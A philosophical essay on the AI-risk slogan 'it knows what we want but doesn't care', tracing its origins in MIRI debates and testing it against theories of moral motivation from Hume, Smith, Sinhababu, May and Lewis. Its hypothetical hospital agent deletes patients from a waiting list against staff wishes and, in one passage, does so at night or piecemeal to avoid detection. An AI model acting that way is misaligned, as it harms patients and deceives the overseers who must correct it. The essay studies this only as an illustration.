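# "It knows what we want but doesn't care": the AI slogan and theories of moral motivation

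## What the slogan says and the ideas needed to judge it

People who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence use the slogan "It knows what we want but doesn't care" to claim that a capable system will know what humans want or value and yet not care about it. They mostly use it to answer the hopeful argument that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant by their instructions. They agree that the machine would understand, but say that this need not change what it does.

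That addition relies on a view about minds that philosophers were disputing long before anyone worried about AI. They disagree about whether someone can understand that an act is wrong and feel no pull at all against doing it. Some think this is possible, and point to people who seem to be like that. Others hold that moral knowledge moves whoever has it, so anyone who isn't moved doesn't really have it. This question belongs to the study of moral motivation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, Connie Rosati asks how moral judgements move us so regularly, and also how they can fail to, "sometimes rather spectacularly". The slogan is false if moral knowledge moves whoever has it and a capable AI would have such knowledge, but both claims are controversial.

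### Where the slogan comes from

The usual starting point is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from November 2007. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until an outcome chosen by the user occurs. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph, lets the pump's scanners pick out the mother's body, and sets the pump to favour futures in which that body is farther from the centre of the building. The pump produces a future in which the gas main explodes and flings her into the air.

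If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction still allows other bad outcomes, because besides distance, the user wants the mother alive, unburned and not terrified, and ideally the family dog alive too. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The pump has no beliefs about what its user wants, so the essay doesn't yet contain the slogan. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top objecting to readers who cited the essay as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that its point was how much information it takes to specify those values. That bears on what people would have to get a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to want, not on what it could predict or understand.

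The objection that provoked the slogan came from Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who seems to have coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence" in 2012 or earlier. He was objecting to a stock story in which an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness puts the whole species on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) stated the objection more fully in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In the story, the same machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet thinks that benevolence towards people might involve forcing them into something violently against their will. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the drip in earnest. Bill Hibbard had made much the same complaint in 2006 about another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. He doubted that an AI could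 be capable of conquering a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face.

Rob Bensinger, arguing MIRI's side, answered Loosemore in September 2013 with "The genie knows, but doesn't care", an essay whose title became the best-known form of the slogan. In it, someone summons a superintelligent genie, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie understood the wish but didn't care what the wisher meant by it. Bensinger thought that people overlook this possibility. They consider whether the genie was too stupid to understand the wish, was too weak to grant it, or hated the wisher, then reject all three explanations and conclude that the disaster couldn't happen.

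Bensinger explained this by contrasting the genie's map with its utility function. The map is its picture of the world. Human beings are part of the world, so a good enough map includes what they value, perhaps in more detail than they could give themselves. The utility function is the rule the genie uses to rank outcomes and choose between them. More intelligence means a better map. But he argued that the map can describe human values perfectly even if the utility function gives them no weight.

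Bensinger drew a second contrast, between the superintelligence and the "seed", the much simpler first program that improves itself until it becomes one. He used it to show why programmers can't just tell the machine to do what we mean and leave the rest to its intelligence. The superintelligence would know exactly what "do what we mean" amounts to, but the programmers have to turn that phrase into code before the superintelligence exists, and the seed isn't clever enough to fill in what they leave out. So they must rely on their own imperfect understanding of human values, which continues to shape what the system pursues long after the system has surpassed it. The later machine could rewrite its own goals, but only its existing goals would give it a motive to do so.

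Loosemore protested that this answered an argument he had never made, that an AI too dumb to understand friendliness would be too dumb to be dangerous. His complaint was that the machine in the story is incoherent. It sincerely pursues human happiness, hears every human say that the drip would make them unhappy, and carries on. He argued that a machine so muddled about one subject ought to be muddled about others, such as how to outwit the people trying to unplug it. In the 2014 paper he imagined the programmers telling the machine that its plan must rest on an error, and said that the doom stories make sense only if it replies "I don't care." Loosemore meant that reply to be absurd, but Bensinger had already accepted it as a fair description of the machine.

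Much of this dispute depends on what the machine's goal is. If the goal is human happiness, in all the subtlety the phrase has for us, then the drip is a mistake and Loosemore is right that a superintelligence wouldn't make it. But the drip isn't a mistake if the goal is something cruder that the programmers merely labelled "happiness". Bensinger has the stronger argument here, because Loosemore assumes that the programmers have already put the subtle goal into the machine, which is the step Bensinger thinks is hard. Loosemore's objection does work against careless versions of the story, in which the AI believes that it is making people happy.

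Loosemore's objection also differs from the philosophers'. He wrote that critics of the doom stories only have to point out an inconsistency and don't need to say anything about human values or morality. He never claimed that moral knowledge motivates whoever has it, so an answer to him doesn't address that claim.

### Two readings of "doesn't care"

Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that Bensinger meant the AI would care about the utility function its programmers gave it and maximise exactly that, without caring what they intended. In Barnett's view, this is nearly the opposite of the disobedience that the slogan can seem to predict. This is the letter reading of the slogan, in which the AI pursues a badly written goal to the letter.

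On the no-concern reading, nobody wrote the system's goal. Training left it with drives of some sort, and these don't involve humans, or not in a way that would do us any good. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue this in the material accompanying their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) condenses the book. One page on the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, lists ways in which an AI might care about us slightly and still ruin us. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because there are so many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Caring doesn't come free" and that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target.

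They also don't expect an AI to start caring about human welfare by thinking harder about itself. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the same site, they argue that an AI able to rewrite itself would fix whatever it considered a flaw. An AI that didn't care about human welfare probably wouldn't consider that a flaw.

The two readings call for different remedies. On the letter reading, a better goal would fix the problem. On the second reading, there is no text to correct, and developers would have to find some way to make the machine care. The letter reading also dates from a time when people pictured programmers writing a utility function by hand, which is not how companies build language models. (Barnett thinks GPT-4's sensible handling of instructions already showed that part of the old problem was easier than MIRI had claimed.) In both readings, the machine knows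 what we want but doesn't care, and its knowledge does nothing to make it care. This shared premise is the one that matters to moral philosophy.

That premise still appears in *Orthogonality*, another page from the 2025 material on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, which describes a superintelligence that wants only to make tiny cubes of titanium. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such a machine "could ace a written exam on ethics" and would probably be much better than people at working out which action is the most moral. But it would still choose whichever action yields the most cubes. They present this as a consequence of the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent could have almost any ultimate aim, however clever or stupid it is.

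The objection has also lasted. In the 2023 Munk debate on AI risk, Melanie Mitchell called the scenario of an AI getting rid of humans to fix climate change an example of the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. A forum post from the same year, *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, gives the standard answer, which is that goals guide actions and are different from knowledge. Most people who work on AI alignment would accept this without question, but it is roughly one side of an unsettled debate in moral philosophy.

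### A waiting list

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a program that can act by itself in the booking system, to shorten the waiting list for operations. The agent can speed up treatment by filling cancelled slots and using empty operating theatres, or it can delete names from the list, which is quicker. It correctly predicts that the staff would welcome the first method and object to the second, but it deletes the names anyway.

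On the letter reading, someone at the hospital wrote the goal as "the fewest possible names on the list", and the agent achieved it. On the no-concern reading, the wording hardly matters. The manager could have written three careful pages about patients' health, and the agent would have understood every line. But its training left it with aims that have nothing to do with patients, and a short list happens to serve those aims.

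The agent could use its prediction in either version. If it expects objections, it might remove the names at night, or a few at a time so that no one notices. Knowledge of what people want can therefore greatly affect behaviour, and people who use the slogan can accept this. They claim that the knowledge doesn't, by itself, motivate the agent not to delete the names.

### What "knows" can mean

The agent predicts that staff would object. Whether it knows that deletion is wrong depends on which of several meanings "know" has, and people on both sides of the argument shift between them.

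The least demanding is *knowledge of wants*, which means having true beliefs about what people desire, approve of or would object to. The hospital agent has this knowledge by stipulation. Its belief that the nurses will protest is the same kind of belief as one about how long a hip replacement takes.

*Knowledge of usage* is the ability to apply moral words to cases as competent speakers do. We can test the agent on three new cases in which a patient is taken off the list: one has died, one has asked to come off, and one is merely slow to answer letters. If the agent calls the last removal unfair or negligent and the other two fine, and does as well on hundreds of further cases, it has knowledge of usage.

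A *moral judgement* is an agent's own view that an act is right or wrong, not a report of what others think. The hospital agent makes one only if it thinks that deleting the names is wrong. Thinking that the staff consider it wrong, or that English speakers would call it "wrong", is not enough.

Someone can have the first two and lack the third. A historian may know which insults required a gentleman to fight under the duelling code, and may readily classify a newly discovered quarrel, without believing that anyone ever had a duty to duel. No one finds it odd that this knowledge doesn't motivate the historian to fight duels.

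Bensinger's map contains knowledge of what we want. The ethics exam that Yudkowsky and Soares describe mainly tests whether the machine knows how people use moral words. They also say the machine would be better than humans at calculating which action is the most moral, which is closer to moral judgement but may still fall short of it. They compare this with humour, where the machine could predict exactly which jokes you will laugh at without finding anything funny. Readers who already think someone can have moral knowledge without being moved by it will accept the comparison. A philosopher who thinks this is impossible will answer that the machine is predicting other people's moral judgements very accurately but hasn't yet made one of its own.

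The hopeful side's argument also has a gap. Even if moral judgements motivate whoever makes them, the hospital agent may not make any, and its excellent predictions don't show that it does. The hopeful side therefore needs the *bridging premise* that a highly capable AI must form moral judgements of the kind that motivate. In the hospital case, this means that a clever enough agent that predicted "the staff would object" would also have to judge that deleting the names is wrong, in a sense that gave it some motive to leave them alone.

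### Judgement, belief and desire

Philosophers usually approach moral motivation by asking what kind of mental state a moral judgement is. The main candidates are belief and desire, which are commonly distinguished by their *direction of fit*. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes the function of a belief as representing accurately how things are, and the function of a desire as getting the world to fit it. If the agent believes that the list holds 900 names when it holds 912, the belief is wrong and the agent should revise it. If the agent wants the list to be empty, the 912 names don't make that desire mistaken, and the agent sets about changing the list instead.

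The *Humean theory*, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, builds on that difference. Humeans hold that motivation always needs a desire and that no belief necessarily brings one with it. On this view, the agent's forecast of angry nurses can't hold it back unless it also wants something that their anger threatens, such as a quiet ward or the nurses' good opinion. Some opponents of the theory think there are *besires*, J. E. J. Altham's word for single states that are both beliefs and desires. An agent's besire that deletion is wrong would be both its belief that deletion is wrong and its desire to avoid it.

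*Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On this view, an agent that judges deletion to be wrong has a belief about deletion, which may be mistaken just as its belief about the number of names may be. Non-cognitivists deny this and take the judgement to be closer to a desire or an attitude. On their view, an agent that judges deletion to be wrong is setting itself against deletion, much like a person who resolves never to do such a thing.

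Another question is whether an agent can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. *Internalism* is the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement is necessarily motivated by it to some degree. On this view, if the hospital agent judges that deleting the names is wrong, it must have at least some inclination to leave them where they are. Internalism would still be true if that inclination were weak, or if a stronger one led the agent to delete the names anyway. Conditional versions add "if rational" or "if psychologically normal", and allow that an agent with some defect of reason or psychology might make the judgement and have no motivation to act on it.

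Internalists claim only that motivation necessarily comes with a moral judgement. Danielle Bromwich (2013) points out that, on this view, the judgement could be a belief or some state that is neither true nor false.

*Externalism* is the view that internalism is false and a person can make a sincere moral judgement without being moved by it. An externalist can say that the hospital agent sincerely thinks deletion is wrong and still deletes 912 names without any reluctance. Externalists often cite people who appear to be in that condition, and Bromwich mentions psychopaths and people with depression as the stock examples.

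This argument centres on the *amoralist*, someone who seems to make moral judgements competently but is not moved by them at all. Rosati's amoralist is apparently rational and strong-willed, and "seemingly makes moral judgments, while remaining utterly indifferent". This description leaves open whether the judgements are real, so internalists can accept that such people exist. They can say that the amoralist uses moral words as others do without really making the judgement. If the hospital agent wrote a faultless paragraph on why deletion wrongs the patients and then carried on deleting, it would look like an amoralist, and philosophers would disagree in the same way about whether it had really made a moral judgement.

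### Three claims that pull against each other

Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, put these pieces together in *The Moral Problem* (1994). The title refers to a clash between three propositions, each of them attractive taken alone. Smith restates them in *The Refined Moral Problem*, and in plain words they come to this:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs, about an objective matter of fact.
2. Anyone who judges that an act is right is necessarily motivated, other things being equal, to do it.
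3. Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and desires and beliefs are separate things, so no belief necessarily motivates on its own.

An earlier paper, Smith (1989), shows how the claims conflict. If an agent judges it right to leave the names on the list, then by the first claim it has a belief. By the second, it can't have that belief, other things being equal, without being motivated to leave the names alone. By the third, being motivated involves having a desire. So the belief necessarily brings a desire with it. But the third claim also makes belief and desire what Hume called "distinct existences", which means it should always be possible to have one without the other. Anyone who accepts two of the claims at full strength has to give up or weaken the remaining one.

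Non-cognitivists reject the first claim. They think moral judgements motivate because they are not merely beliefs. If the hospital agent has no inclination at all against deletion, then on their view it has not judged deletion wrong, however well it predicts the nurses' behaviour and uses moral vocabulary. They can accept the slogan if "knows" means knowing what people want or how they use moral words.

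Externalists reject the second claim. They allow that the agent might have a genuine moral belief and no motive to act on it. In their view, people ordinarily act on their moral judgements because most people have something the agent lacks, such as a desire to do what is right. The slogan could then be true in every sense of "knows", including the sense that involves moral judgement.

Anti-Humeans reject the third. They include believers in besires and philosophers who take virtue to be a kind of knowledge. They hold that an agent that really grasped the wrongness of deletion would have some motive against it, without needing a separate desire. Of the three camps, this one most threatens the slogan, because it makes the motive part of the knowledge. But an anti-Humean who wants reassurance about the hospital agent still needs the bridging premise, because the agent may never do more than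 predict what the staff will say.

Smith hoped to keep all three by weakening the second to say that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. An agent could then judge deletion wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, but it would be irrational. How much this helps depends on whether an agent can be irrational in what it wants for its own sake. If it can't, an agent that wants only a short list of things makes no mistake in wanting them. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith gave an account of how such wants could be irrational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects that account and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent.

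## The Humean case for separating belief from desire

The slogan relies on the Humean claim that no belief necessarily motivates on its own. David Hume defended an early version of it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". He counted desires, aversions and emotions as passions, and thought of reason as the ability to discover what is true. Suppose a man learns through reason that there is water in the next room. He will go and get it if he wants a drink, but if he wants nothing, the belief will not move him to act.

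Beliefs can be false because they represent the world as being a certain way. Hume's main argument is that passions don't represent anything, so they can't be false or conflict with anything we discover by reason. He notoriously concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. We can criticise a passion as unreasonable only indirectly, by finding fault with a belief behind it.

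Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, illustrates this with an example from Bernard Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a glass that actually holds gin and petrol. If we tell him he has no reason to drink it, then on Hume's account we are criticising his belief about the glass, not his desire for a gin and tonic. Similarly, someone could talk the hospital agent out of deleting names by pointing out that the booking system restores them overnight. But if the agent wants a short list for its own sake, no fact about the system will show that that desire is mistaken.

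Smith thinks Hume went slightly too far, because reason does impose some rules on desire. Someone who wants to buy a Picasso, believes the painting in front of him is one, and has no inclination to buy it is irrational, even if nothing is wrong with his beliefs. But this rule only covers what people should want given what they already want, and it gives the hospital agent no reason to start caring about patients.

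Hume also had a theory of morality, which fits the slogan less well. As Sinhababu (2008) recounts in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Hume argued that moral judgements influence what people do, that reason alone can't do this, and that moral judgements therefore don't come from reason. Hume would have agreed that no amount of information could make the agent care. But he would probably have denied that an agent with no feeling against deletion had judged it wrong. People who think a machine could make moral judgements and not care need Hume's theory of motivation without his theory of morality. (Scholars dispute even the standard reading of Hume. Radcliffe (2006), in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism in Hume's metaethics*, argues that his philosophy of mind leaves room for moral beliefs that motivate.)

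### Smith's argument from goals

By the 1980s the Humean view was so widespread that Smith called it a "dogma", as Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) defends it as a view about *motivating reasons*, the states of mind that explain why someone acted, as distinct from the considerations that would justify the act. Holton's lecture notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (2009), give the example of standing on somebody's foot. That you are hurting him is a reason to get off. If you stay because you want to hurt him, your motivating reason is that desire together with your belief that standing there hurts him.

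Smith's argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

The second step relies on direction of fit. A night porter who wants the ward door shut and finds it open has grounds for shutting it, whereas if he only believed it was shut, he would have to give up that belief. Smith concludes that a belief is the wrong kind of state to be a goal, so however many beliefs the porter has about the door, he needs something else before he will close it.

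"Desire" has to be a very broad word here. Smith denies that a desire must feel like anything, so a dull sense of duty can count. But hopes, wishes and intentions are also states that the world must fit, and they don't all seem to be desires. I can decide to intend to go to the dentist, for example, but I can't decide to want to. Smith responds by replacing "desire" with "pro-attitude", a term for any state that the world must fit. Holton warns that this could make the theory trivial. If a desire is whatever gets people to act, then every action has a desire behind it by definition, and the argument doesn't threaten the view that moral beliefs can motivate.

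Even if we accept every step, the argument shows only that a desire is present when somebody acts, not where the desire came from. Thomas Nagel had already pointed out in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people arrive at some of their desires by deliberating. A woman who becomes convinced that she ought to give blood may come to want to do so. She then has the desire that Smith's argument requires, but her belief may have produced it.

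Smith accepts that this could happen. In *Reason and Desire* he argues that a belief could rationally explain a new desire without being a motive for it. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, will conclude that the match is off. Those beliefs explain the conclusion, but we wouldn't call them motives for it. Smith thinks that moral beliefs could explain desires in the same way, and that his theory of motivation is neutral on whether they do. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith's original paper in *Mind*, objected that he hadn't identified the central issue between the two sides, let alone settled it.

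Smith's weakened internalism holds that a rational agent that judged deletion wrong would have some desire to avoid it. This is consistent with his argument from goals, because the judgement and the desire could still be two separate states. For the slogan, where that desire comes from matters more than whether the agent has it.

### One state with two contents

Humeans also use direction of fit against besires. The porter gives up the belief that the door is shut when he finds it open, but keeps the desire that it be shut. A single state that was both the belief and the desire would have to disappear and persist at once, so it seems there can't be besires.

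The standard objection is that a besire needn't have the same content in both roles. Holton's example is the belief that racism is wrong. If that belief comes with any desire, it is a desire that there be less racism. Nobody thinks it comes with a desire to make racism wrong or to stop it from being wrong. In the hospital case, the belief half would be "deleting names is wrong", and the desire half would direct the agent not to delete them. Discovering that all the patients had asked to come off the list would be a reason to revise the view that deletion is wrong. Discovering that a colleague was deleting names without asking would be a reason to stop the colleague. These responses are compatible, so the supposed contradiction disappears.

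A Humean can ask why a besire should count as one state. If the agent could lose the inclination and keep the view, it would be more natural to say that the agent had a belief and a desire that usually occurred together. Defenders of besires therefore have to say that the agent can't lose one and keep the other. Humeans doubt this, partly because depression seems to remove people's motivation while leaving their moral views intact. The definition of direction of fit doesn't settle this dispute, which is about which minds are possible.

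The idea of fit is also rather loose. It could describe how beliefs and desires tend to behave, but people cling to beliefs despite the evidence, and they often stop wanting things they can't get. A definition based on tendencies would leave room for mixed cases. The idea could instead describe how beliefs and desires ought to behave, but then it is less obvious why we could infer from it which of them causes action. Holton concludes that Smith can only appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more kinds of thing than we need. On this view, besires are possible but don't help to explain anything.

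### Whether desire explains enough

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, takes up the case for simplicity and defends a stronger theory than Smith's. He claims that action always requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and requires nothing else in the mind. He also claims that reasoning can change people's desires only if it starts from a desire they already have. This second claim would fill the gap in Smith's argument, because it means that nobody can reason from moral belief alone to a new desire. Without it, Sinhababu wrote in 2008, reason is hardly a slave to the passions, because it "can raise an army of new desires" to oppose the old ones.

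Much of the debate has centred on Roberta, a student Stephen Darwall invented in *Impartial Reason* (1983). After a comfortable small-town childhood, she goes to university and sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from brown lung, earn low wages, and have employers who break the law to keep unions out. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says she needn't have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering, and that becoming vividly aware of the workers' situation could have been enough to motivate her.

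Sinhababu thinks Roberta's dismay shows that she already had the desire. On his account, desires not only produce actions but also direct our attention, please us when we learn that we are more likely to get what we want, and upset us when we learn the opposite. If Roberta already wanted people not to suffer, discovering how much they do suffer would upset her in this way. She could have had this desire even though she had never thought about the subject. Sinhababu strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but on most days he doesn't think about it, because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe.

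He also imagines a man called Pinkerton, who watches the same film and understands it just as well. Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and is a bit of a sadist, and he leaves wanting a summer job as one of management's anti-union thugs. If the same information can lead two people to want opposite things, something besides information must account for the difference. Pinkerton closely resembles the machine in the slogan. A philosopher who thinks that virtue is knowledge will say that Pinkerton has missed something about the workers' suffering, however well he could describe the film.

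An anti-Humean could say that Roberta's belief about injustice produced both her dismay and her desire to help. Sinhababu replies that this makes the theory more complicated. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust are desires. The anti-Humean accepts these and adds another source of motivation, which we don't need if ordinary desires can explain Roberta's case too.

Sinhababu tries the same approach on the feeling of obligation, which some philosophers have thought desire couldn't explain. A teacher has promised to return her students' essays in the morning, and friends invite her to a party. She stays home to mark the essays, and says she is doing what she has to do, not what she wants to do. Sinhababu explains this with the difference between wanting something and being averse to its opposite. Missing the party disappoints her, whereas the thought of facing her students without the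 essays makes her anxious. Humeans and their opponents both need aversions anyway, to explain why someone moves away from a swarm of bees, so the Humean can account for the teacher without adding anything to the theory.

*Humean Moral Motivation* (2013) adds an argument from evolution. Other primates sometimes help one another, and beliefs and desires seem enough to explain it. Since we share ancestors with them, we should expect our moral behaviour to have evolved from the same psychology, unless there is good evidence of something new. This gives some support to the Humean view of humans, but none to a Humean view of machines, which don't have those ancestors.

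### May's replies

In *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, May (2013) defends the anti-Humean side. He agrees with Humeans that people need a desire in order to act intentionally, and he doesn't rely on besires (single states that are both beliefs and desires). He denies only that the desire they act on must always come from an earlier desire. Roberta may have come to want to help simply because she came to believe that she should.

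May starts from the way people normally explain what they do. In 2010 Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison for allegedly lewd behaviour at a concert in 1969, and said he just thought it was the right thing to do. May searched the web and got over 35 million results for phrases like "because it was the right thing to do" and "because she thought it was the right thing to do", compared with 4.5 million for phrases like "because he wanted to do the right thing". Humeans have to say that most of these explanations leave out a desire, and May thinks it is up to them to prove it.

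I doubt the search results prove much. People also say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, and no one infers that she didn't want to stay dry. We tend to leave out whatever the listener can guess. May's case is better when he turns to the Humean arguments themselves.

May answers the argument from simplicity by pointing out that psychologists have usually had to add parts to the mind as they learned more about it. They used to speak of memory, and now distinguish short-term from long-term memory and episodic from procedural memory. He also questions whether the Humean theory is much simpler than his own, which uses the same beliefs and desires and adds one kind of transition between them. Humeans already accept a similar transition, because they think a belief about means can produce a new desire in someone who already desires the end. And simplicity should decide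 between theories only when they explain the facts equally well, and May disputes that these two do.

May gives a similar reply to James Lenman, who tried to extend Smith's argument about goals. Lenman thinks that a belief could cause a desire by itself, but that the desire would make no sense, like wanting to put parsley on the moon because you have learned there is none there. May replies that the two cases are quite different, because the belief that an act is right shows what Roberta saw in it, while the belief that there is no parsley on the moon doesn't show what anyone could see in putting some there.

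May also asks where the earliest desires come from. If every desire had to come from another desire, the series would never end. So Humeans must allow that some desires simply arise, and that we can still make sense of what people do because of them. May sees no principled reason to treat a desire that arises from a moral belief differently. A Humean can answer that hunger arises without reasoning, and that the dispute is about what reasoning can do, but this repeats the Humean position without giving a new argument for it.

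I think May shows that his kind of theory is coherent and that Humeans haven't refuted it. But he accepts that some people move from "I should" to "I want to" and others don't. He attributes the difference to a disposition, and says that people who have it are better constituted. If the hospital agent lacked that disposition, it could judge that deleting the names was wrong and still have no desire to leave them alone. So one can reject the Humean theory, as May does, and still think that the slogan might be true.

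### Lewis's proof

David Lewis, also a Humean, looked for a more decisive argument than simplicity. In "Desire as Belief" (1988), he imagines you voting on which of two candidates a philosophy department should hire. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. An anti-Humean may say that your belief has overruled your desires. Lewis's Humean replies that there are different kinds of desire, and that you must also have desired the better outcome. Lewis then considers the theory that desiring something simply is believing it to be good, and tries to show that this theory contradicts the standard theory of rational choice.

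That theory, Bayesian decision theory, describes an agent with two functions. *C*, the agent's credence, measures how strongly it believes each proposition, from 0 to 1. *V* measures how much it wants each proposition to be true, and for this purpose we can put *V* on the same scale. *V* works as an average. If A could come true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on, then

V(A) = V(A₁) × C(A₁ given A) + V(A₂) × C(A₂ given A) + …

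So how much the agent wants A depends on how much it wants each way A could come true, and how likely each way is if A is true.

Lewis writes Å, or "A-halo", for the proposition that A is good. The theory he attacks, *desire as belief*, holds that V(A) = C(Å) for every rational credence function, so an agent that is 70% confident that something is good must want it to degree 0.7.

Now let the agent learn that A is true. This eliminates the possibilities in which A is false. It doesn't change how likely A₁ or A₂ is given A, so V(A) stays the same. The agent's credence in Å, however, is now whatever C(Å given A) was before. Since desire as belief must still hold, V(A) must equal C(Å given A). But V(A) also equalled C(Å) before the agent learned anything. It follows that

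C(Å given A) = C(Å).

In other words, the truth of A must never be evidence about whether A is good. This would have to hold for every rational agent, whatever the agent had learned, and counterexamples are easy to find.

Let A be "the names stay on the list" and Å be "it is good for the names to stay". The hospital agent begins with a credence of 0.5 in each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Then a reliable nurse tells it, "If those names come off, it would have been good to keep them." This rules out the combination in which the names come off and keeping them wouldn't have been good. The agent has learned "A or Å", and each of the other three combinations now has a probability of 1/3.

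| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| Names stay, and staying is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Names stay, and staying isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Names come off, and staying is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Names come off, and staying isn't good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the nurse spoke, C(Å) and C(Å given A) were both 1/2. Afterwards C(Å) is 2/3, because staying is good in two of the three remaining combinations. C(Å given A) is still 1/2, because the names stay in two of the three, and staying is good in one of those two. Desire as belief requires V(A) to be both 2/3 and 1/2. The nurse's remark made the agent more confident that it is good for the names to stay, but gave it no information about what things will be like if they do, so according to decision theory its desire does not change.

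This short proof comes from Lewis's 1996 sequel. His 1988 proof was more complicated and covered cases in which an agent changes its credences without becoming certain of anything. Hájek and Pettit explain and accept both proofs in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). They add that it doesn't help to loosen the theory so that desire only roughly equals the belief, or is proportional to it, because new information can make the two differ widely.

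### Answers to Lewis

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed changing the formula to V(A) = C(Å given A). How much an agent wants A should then match its credence that A is good, conditional on A being true. In the hospital case, both sides stay at 1/2 after the nurse speaks. The change is natural because V(A) was always about what things would be like if A were true.

It also brings Price close to a view that Lewis did not refute. Suppose that every outcome is either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0, and let G be the proposition that the outcome is good. The formula for averages then gives V(A) = C(G given A), so the agent wants A to the extent that A would make a good outcome likely. Lewis called this *desire by necessity*, because every rational agent necessarily wants G. He accepted that it is a form of anti-Humeanism, but thought it was the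 wrong form. The agent wants something and has beliefs about how to get it, as Hume said. The view departs from Hume in holding that a rational agent has no choice about wanting G.

Goodness usually comes in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) allows for this by saying that a rational person wants things in proportion to how good they expect them to be. He thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this view. Presumably a Humean would add that what counts as good depends on what the person cares about. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) treats Broome's view as the same as desire by necessity, and argues that this view too fails, except in trivial cases, when combined with three other reasonable conditions.

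Lewis's proof does not rule out desire by necessity. If G means that things turn out well for everybody, then on that view a machine that wanted only titanium cubes would be irrational, however good it was at making them. Lewis's theorem therefore supports the slogan much less than it first appears to.

Hájek and Pettit found another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion, which depends on the assumption that Å is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. On some theories, what is good or right depends on the agent's own state of mind. On the simplest, "this is good" means "I approve of this". On a more plausible theory, the right act is the one that would do the most good by the agent's own estimates. When the nurse speaks, those estimates change, so "it is right to keep the names" may come to express a different proposition, and the agent's credence in the new proposition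 could still be 1/2.

Lewis anticipated this and thought it "too easy". For almost any agent, we could find some proposition whose probability happened to match the strength of the agent's desire for A, but we would have no reason to think the proposition meant that A was objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that a theory of what is right can limit which proposition we choose, so the choice needn't be arbitrary. Disagreement is still a problem. If "good" reports what the speaker approves of, John and Mary don't contradict each other when he calls something good and she denies it. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can take such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

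We can't assume that with the hospital agent. If "good" means "I approve of this", and the agent approves only of short lists, then it correctly believes that deletion is good, and acts on that belief. The theory about estimates is more promising, since it can use one standard of goodness for everyone. But Hájek and Pettit say they are only showing that Lewis's proof doesn't refute these theories, not arguing for any of them.

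A few philosophers reject the proof itself. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, says that most critics accept the proof and merely play down its consequences, but he thinks it depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. *Desire Expectation Invariance* challenges the step where learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. In the usual version of the decision theory Lewis used, anything the agent is certain of has a value of zero because it is no longer news, so learning A would normally change V(A). This is a fair objection to the short proof. But the same paper finds that desire as belief still fails without that step if there are only two levels of goodness, so the objection does not rescue the simple version.

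### How far the arguments reach

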